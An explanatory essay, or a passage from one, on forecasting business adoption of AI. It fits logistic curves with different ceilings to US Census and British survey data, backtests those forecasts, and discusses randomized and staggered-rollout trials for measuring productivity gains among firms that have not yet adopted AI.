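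AI use also varies by industry. In Britain, Ingham reports, 61% of information and communication businesses use AI, followed by 45% in real estate and 39% in both finance and business services. In the American survey, 39.7% of information firms were using AI and about 42% expected to be within six months. Retailers expected to go from around 14% to about 17%. That is much faster growth in proportion, as we would expect if information firms are closer to their ceiling. But the expected rise among information firms is small, and their rate had not changed significantly since December.

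Small groups of firms have noisy data, so a forecaster who fits a separate curve to every industry would mistake random movements for information about the ceiling. It is safer to split firms into a few large groups and pull each group's estimated adoption speed toward the average for all groups unless its own data are precise, as Sultan and colleagues did with new and old products.

### What non-users say

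Early adoption data are little help in estimating how many firms will eventually adopt AI, so the forecaster needs evidence from firms that have not adopted it. The simplest source is their own explanation of why they haven't.

Between December 2023 and February 2024, the Census Bureau asked firms that did not expect to use AI in the next six months why not. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2024) report in *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* that 80.9% said AI was not applicable to their business. The next most common reason, given by 7.3%, was that they did not know what AI could do. Bonney and colleagues give barber shops, nail salons and dry cleaners as examples of businesses that may not yet see a use for AI.

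The Bureau repeated the exercise from November 2025 to February 2026. Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* reports that the state's results closely track the national ones. Among North Carolina firms without plans to use AI, about 63% said it was not applicable, about 22% cited a lack of knowledge, and about 22% cited worries about privacy or security. Only about 7% mentioned cost, which suggests that cheaper AI alone would not lead many of these firms to adopt it.

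These percentages are shares of firms without plans, so we need to convert them into shares of all firms. In early 2024, 70.6% of firms did not expect to use AI, and multiplying that by 80.9% gives 57% of all firms. If none of those firms ever adopted AI, adoption could reach at most 43%. In North Carolina, 19% of firms already used AI, so at most about 81% could be without plans. Multiplying that by 63% gives at most about 51% of all firms.

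In the British survey, 32% of businesses used AI in 2026, 6% planned to, 24% had no plans and 38% said it was not relevant to them. These shares add up to 100%, so they evidently cover all businesses and need no conversion.

| Survey | Firms that say AI does not apply to them | Ceiling if they never adopt and all others do |
|---|---|---|
| United States, early 2024 | 57% | 43% |
| United Kingdom, 2025 | 51% | 49% |
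| North Carolina, winter 2025–26 | at most 51% | at least 49% |
| United Kingdom, 2026 | 38% | 62% |

The British ceiling rose by 13 points in a year, so the 2025 answers were not a fixed limit. The American figures are harder to compare because the earlier question covered only the production of goods and services. A hairdresser who has no use for AI in cutting hair, for example, might still use it in advertising.

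Businesses' stated plans are an even weaker guide to the ceiling, although they are useful for forecasting the next few months. In 2025 only 5% of British businesses were planning to introduce AI, yet the share using it rose by 16 points within a year. Even if every business with a plan had carried it out, the other 11 points would have had to come from businesses without one.

The comparison between the two British surveys comes from Dwelly, a lettings company that is building AI software for managing property. Dwelly gains if readers think resistance to AI is fading, but its figures are easy to check against the government's tables.

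"Not applicable" can mean that a manager has looked at AI and found no use for it, or has never looked. In the British survey, 65% of non-adopters cited the lack of a clear business case or proven return, which could also mean either. The table is therefore best read as a limit on uptake of the products that firms know about today.

Older technologies and leading users provide a little more evidence about the ceiling. Tractors eventually reached about 90% of Midwestern farms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports 50 to 60% use among very large firms in the leading industries, so their ceiling is probably at least that high. For American firms as a whole, the evidence supports a range rather than a single number, and 30% to 90% is reasonable. The ceiling would be about 30% if hardly any firms adopt AI beyond those already planning to, 50% if most firms that now call AI inapplicable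 stay out, and 90% if AI spreads as widely as the tractor did.

### Three curves through two points

The forecaster then fits one logistic curve for each ceiling *L* in the range. Converting each reading *y* to ln(*y*/(*L* − *y*)) turns the curve into a straight line, so the two readings, taken 0.88 years apart, become ln(17.3/(*L* − 17.3)) and ln(24.6/(*L* − 24.6)). For a ceiling of 50%, these are −0.637 and −0.032. Dividing their difference, 0.605, by 0.88 gives a speed *k* of 0.69 a year. Two more years add 1.37 to the second value, giving 1.34, which converts back to 40% of firms.

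| Ceiling | Speed (*k*) | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 28% | 30% | 30% |
| 50% | 0.69 | 33% | 40% | 48% |
| 90% | 0.52 | 35% | 46% | 75% |

All three curves pass exactly through both readings, so the forecast for October 2028 should be a range, from 30% to 46%. Reporting only the middle figure would hide most of the uncertainty. The range doesn't account for error in the readings. If the October 2026 rate had been measured at 23.8%, as it was two weeks earlier, the curve with the 90% ceiling would give 43% for 2028 instead of 46%. That 3-point drop is half the difference between the forecasts for the 50% and 90% ceilings.

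The readings in between weakly favor the higher ceilings. The survey found 21.5% in the period ending July 12, 2026. The curve with a 30% ceiling gives 23.1% for that date, and the other two give 22.6% and 22.5%. All three are too high because growth was slow at first and faster later, but the curve with the lowest ceiling is off by the most.

### Forecasting the fastest growth instead

Some features of an S-curve are easier to estimate early than its ceiling. One is the fastest growth it will reach, in percentage points a year. On a logistic curve that happens at half the ceiling, and putting *y* = *L*/2 into the growth equation gives

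$$G=\frac{kL}{4}$$

When a forecaster raises the ceiling, the fitted speed falls, and the two changes partly cancel in *G*. For the three curves above, *G* is 10.3, 8.6 and 11.7 points a year. The highest ceiling is three times the lowest, but the highest growth rate is only about a third above the lowest.

Energy researchers have used this quantity to judge forecasts of renewable power. Aleh Cherp and colleagues fitted growth curves to each country's record in *National growth dynamics of wind and solar power compared to the growth required for global climate targets* (2021) and looked for countries where growth had stopped accelerating. In those countries, onshore wind growth had typically peaked at 0.8% of total electricity supply per year, with the middle half of countries between 0.6% and 1.1%. Solar growth had typically peaked at 0.6%, with the middle half between 0.4% and 0.9%.

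Cherp and colleagues then compared these rates with scenarios for limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Half of the scenarios needed wind power worldwide to grow by more than 1.3% of electricity supply a year, faster than most countries had ever managed. The comparison did not require knowing what share of electricity wind would eventually supply. They also found that countries that started later moved through the stages of adoption more quickly but did not reach higher peak rates. This counts against assuming that late adopters of a technology always catch up by growing faster at their peak.

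The same check works for AI. Suppose someone forecasts that 70% of American firms will use AI by October 2028. The rate would have to rise by 23 points a year for two years, about twice the highest *G* in the example. The fastest rise in any national business survey described here was 16 points in a year, in Britain. At that pace the American rate would reach 57%, so the forecaster would need to explain why American firms will adopt AI faster than firms in any of those surveys have.

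The method is weak at AI's current stage because nobody knows the peak rate until growth stops speeding up, and a peak estimated before then is closer to a lower limit. Under the old BTOS question, Poleg's fitted trend rose from 1.2 points a year to 4.4, so a forecaster who took the earlier figure as the peak would have been wrong by a factor of nearly four. Cherp and colleagues avoided the problem by using only countries where growth had stopped speeding up. For AI, that would mean taking the peak rate from industries or countries where growth has already slowed, once there are some.

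### Hiding the latest data

The best protection against a bad method is to test it on past data, by removing the most recent readings, forecasting them from the rest, and comparing the forecast with what happened. The old BTOS series allows this test because its question stayed the same from September 2023 to autumn 2025. Bonney and colleagues report that 3.7% of firms used AI in September 2023 and 5.4% in February 2024. The table extends curves through those two readings to August 2025, when the Bureau measured 9.7%.

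| Method | Forecast for August 2025 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic with ceiling of 100% | 18% | 9 points too high |
| Logistic with ceiling of 20% | 13% | 4 points too high |
| Straight line | 11% | under 2 points too high |
| Logistic with ceiling of 10% | 9% | under 1 point too low |

The curve with a ceiling of 10% scores best, but it is obviously wrong. It has adoption growing by about one point a year in August 2025, when Poleg's trend put actual growth at 4.4 points a year. It did well because growth paused in 2024 and then resumed, and the curve happened to be near the right level on the day of the test. A forecaster should therefore score growth as well as the level, and repeat the test from several starting dates so that the result doesn't depend on one date.

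The new series is long enough to test a twelve-week forecast but not a one-year forecast. Logistic curves with three different ceilings, drawn through the readings for November 16, 2025 and July 12, 2026, give forecasts of 22.8% to 23.1% for October 4. The actual figure was 24.6%, at least 1.5 points above all three. Part of the miss may come from the new sample that began in late July. Even so, the error was several times the spread between the forecasts, so varying the ceiling alone gives too narrow a range. Adding the typical error from past tests at the same horizon makes the range more realistic.

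Firms' own expectations can be put to the same test. A summary of *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* for a National Academies event reported that, based on firms' expectations, adoption would rise to about 22% by fall 2026. Adoption was already 23.8% in early September.

### Measuring gains among people who have not adopted

None of these steps measures what the remaining firms will gain. That requires an experiment that includes people who would not have signed up on their own.

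Researchers can make AI easier to adopt for randomly chosen firms, even though they can't order any firm to use it. Economists call this an encouragement design. Suppose a ministry finds 2,000 firms that don't use AI and offers a randomly chosen half of them free software, setup and training. After a year, 40% of the firms with the offer use AI, compared with 15% of the others, and output per worker is 1% higher on average in the group with the offer. Dividing that 1% by the 25-point difference in adoption gives a gain of 4% for the firms that adopted AI because of the offer. These firms resemble the next wave of adopters much more than today's users do.

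If the training also taught managers to keep better accounts, some of the 4% would be due to better accounting. The ministry could reduce this problem by giving the other half of the firms an equally long training session on something unrelated to AI.

Such trials need many firms, because output per worker also varies for other reasons. If the typical variation is 20%, a trial needs about 6,300 firms in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference, so the 2,000 firms in the example would be far too few. An offer generous enough to raise adoption by 50 percentage points instead of 25 would double the difference and cut the number of firms needed to a quarter, or about 1,600 in each half.

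In their review, Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025) divide the evidence on AI and productivity into non-experimental studies of whole firms and experimental or near-experimental studies of tasks. One reason most experiments look at individual tasks may be that time spent on a support call varies much less than a company's sales. A task experiment therefore gives a precise answer with a few hundred people, but it leaves out what happens to the saved time afterward.

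A company that plans to give everyone the tool can still run an experiment by rolling it out to teams in random order and comparing the teams that have it with those still waiting. If managers chose the order, they would usually start with the team that asked first, and the early results would again come from enthusiasts.

Staggered rollouts can mislead if the comparison group already has AI. Suppose team 1 gets the tool in January and is 2% above its starting level in the first half of the year and 6% above it in the second, as people learn to use it. Team 2 gets the tool in July and gains 2% by the end of the year. Between the two halves, team 2 improves by 2 points and team 1 by 4, so a researcher who compares these changes would conclude that the tool made team 2 worse by 2 points, even though both teams gained. Comparing each team only with teams that have not started yet avoids this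 error.

The choice of sites needs as much care as the choice of people. Opower's first ten trials overstated the later results because the most enthusiastic electricity companies went first. To avoid this, a researcher can draw a random list of firms before approaching any, and report how many refused. If 20 of 60 firms take part and gain 6%, and the 40 that refused would have gained between nothing and 6%, the average for all 60 lies between 2% and 6%. That range is wide, but a trial that recruits volunteers has the same uncertainty, even though the range isn't reported.

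### A trial in 66 firms

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) followed 7,137 office workers at 66 firms for six months. They gave randomly chosen workers an AI tool built into the email, meeting and writing software that everyone already used. In the second half of the experiment, 80% of the workers with access used the tool. Those users spent two hours less on email each week and did less work outside regular hours. Dillon and colleagues detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks that workers did.

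Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week. This figure is useful because the workers did not choose whether to have the tool, so the 80% who took it up must include many people who would never have looked for it themselves. If a firm is deciding whether to extend AI from a few volunteers to the whole office, this is better evidence than a survey of those volunteers.

The 66 firms had agreed to take part, however, so the result may not hold for firms that would have turned the trial down. The trial also gave the tool to individuals, while the largest gains from electricity and computers came after whole organizations changed how they worked. And the trial tested early versions of the tool, which has since improved. The trial can't show what a reluctant firm will gain from the AI of 2027, but researchers can reuse its design at such a firm.

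### Observations that would settle the disagreement

Over the next year, a BTOS reading above 30% would rule out the lowest ceiling, which is 30%, but the survey probably could not distinguish between the others. The curves with ceilings of 50% and 90% differ by only two points in October 2027. By October 2028, however, the first would be growing by about 6 points a year and the second by about 12, a difference that even a noisy survey should show. This works only if the Census Bureau does not change the new question.

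The Census Bureau could measure how many firms stop using AI from data it already has, because it contacts the same businesses every twelve weeks for a year. In early 2024, according to Bonney and colleagues, 14.5% of firms that used AI did not expect to be using it six months later, and another 17.6% did not know. These are expectations, and the share that actually stopped could be higher or lower. If the Bureau published the share of AI users in one round who still use it twelve weeks later, forecasters could tell whether growth has slowed because few firms are left to adopt AI or because existing users are stopping.

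Settling the dispute over gains requires comparing firms that adopted at different times. If the firms with the most to gain adopt first, those that adopt in 2027 should gain less in their first year than those that adopted in 2025 did in theirs. But AI will have improved in between, which could hide or reverse the decline. An experiment avoids this problem by giving different kinds of non-users the same tools in the same year.

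The most informative version would group firms by their reasons for not using AI. A government could take firms that call AI "not applicable", say they lack knowledge, or worry about privacy, and offer free setup to a random half of each group. If the "not applicable" firms try AI and gain almost nothing, they were right, and the ceiling in the table of non-users' answers is about as high as adoption will go until the technology changes. If they gain as much as the others, a large part of the economy is making a mistake by not using AI, and early adopters' results are a better guide to the rest than the pessimists think.
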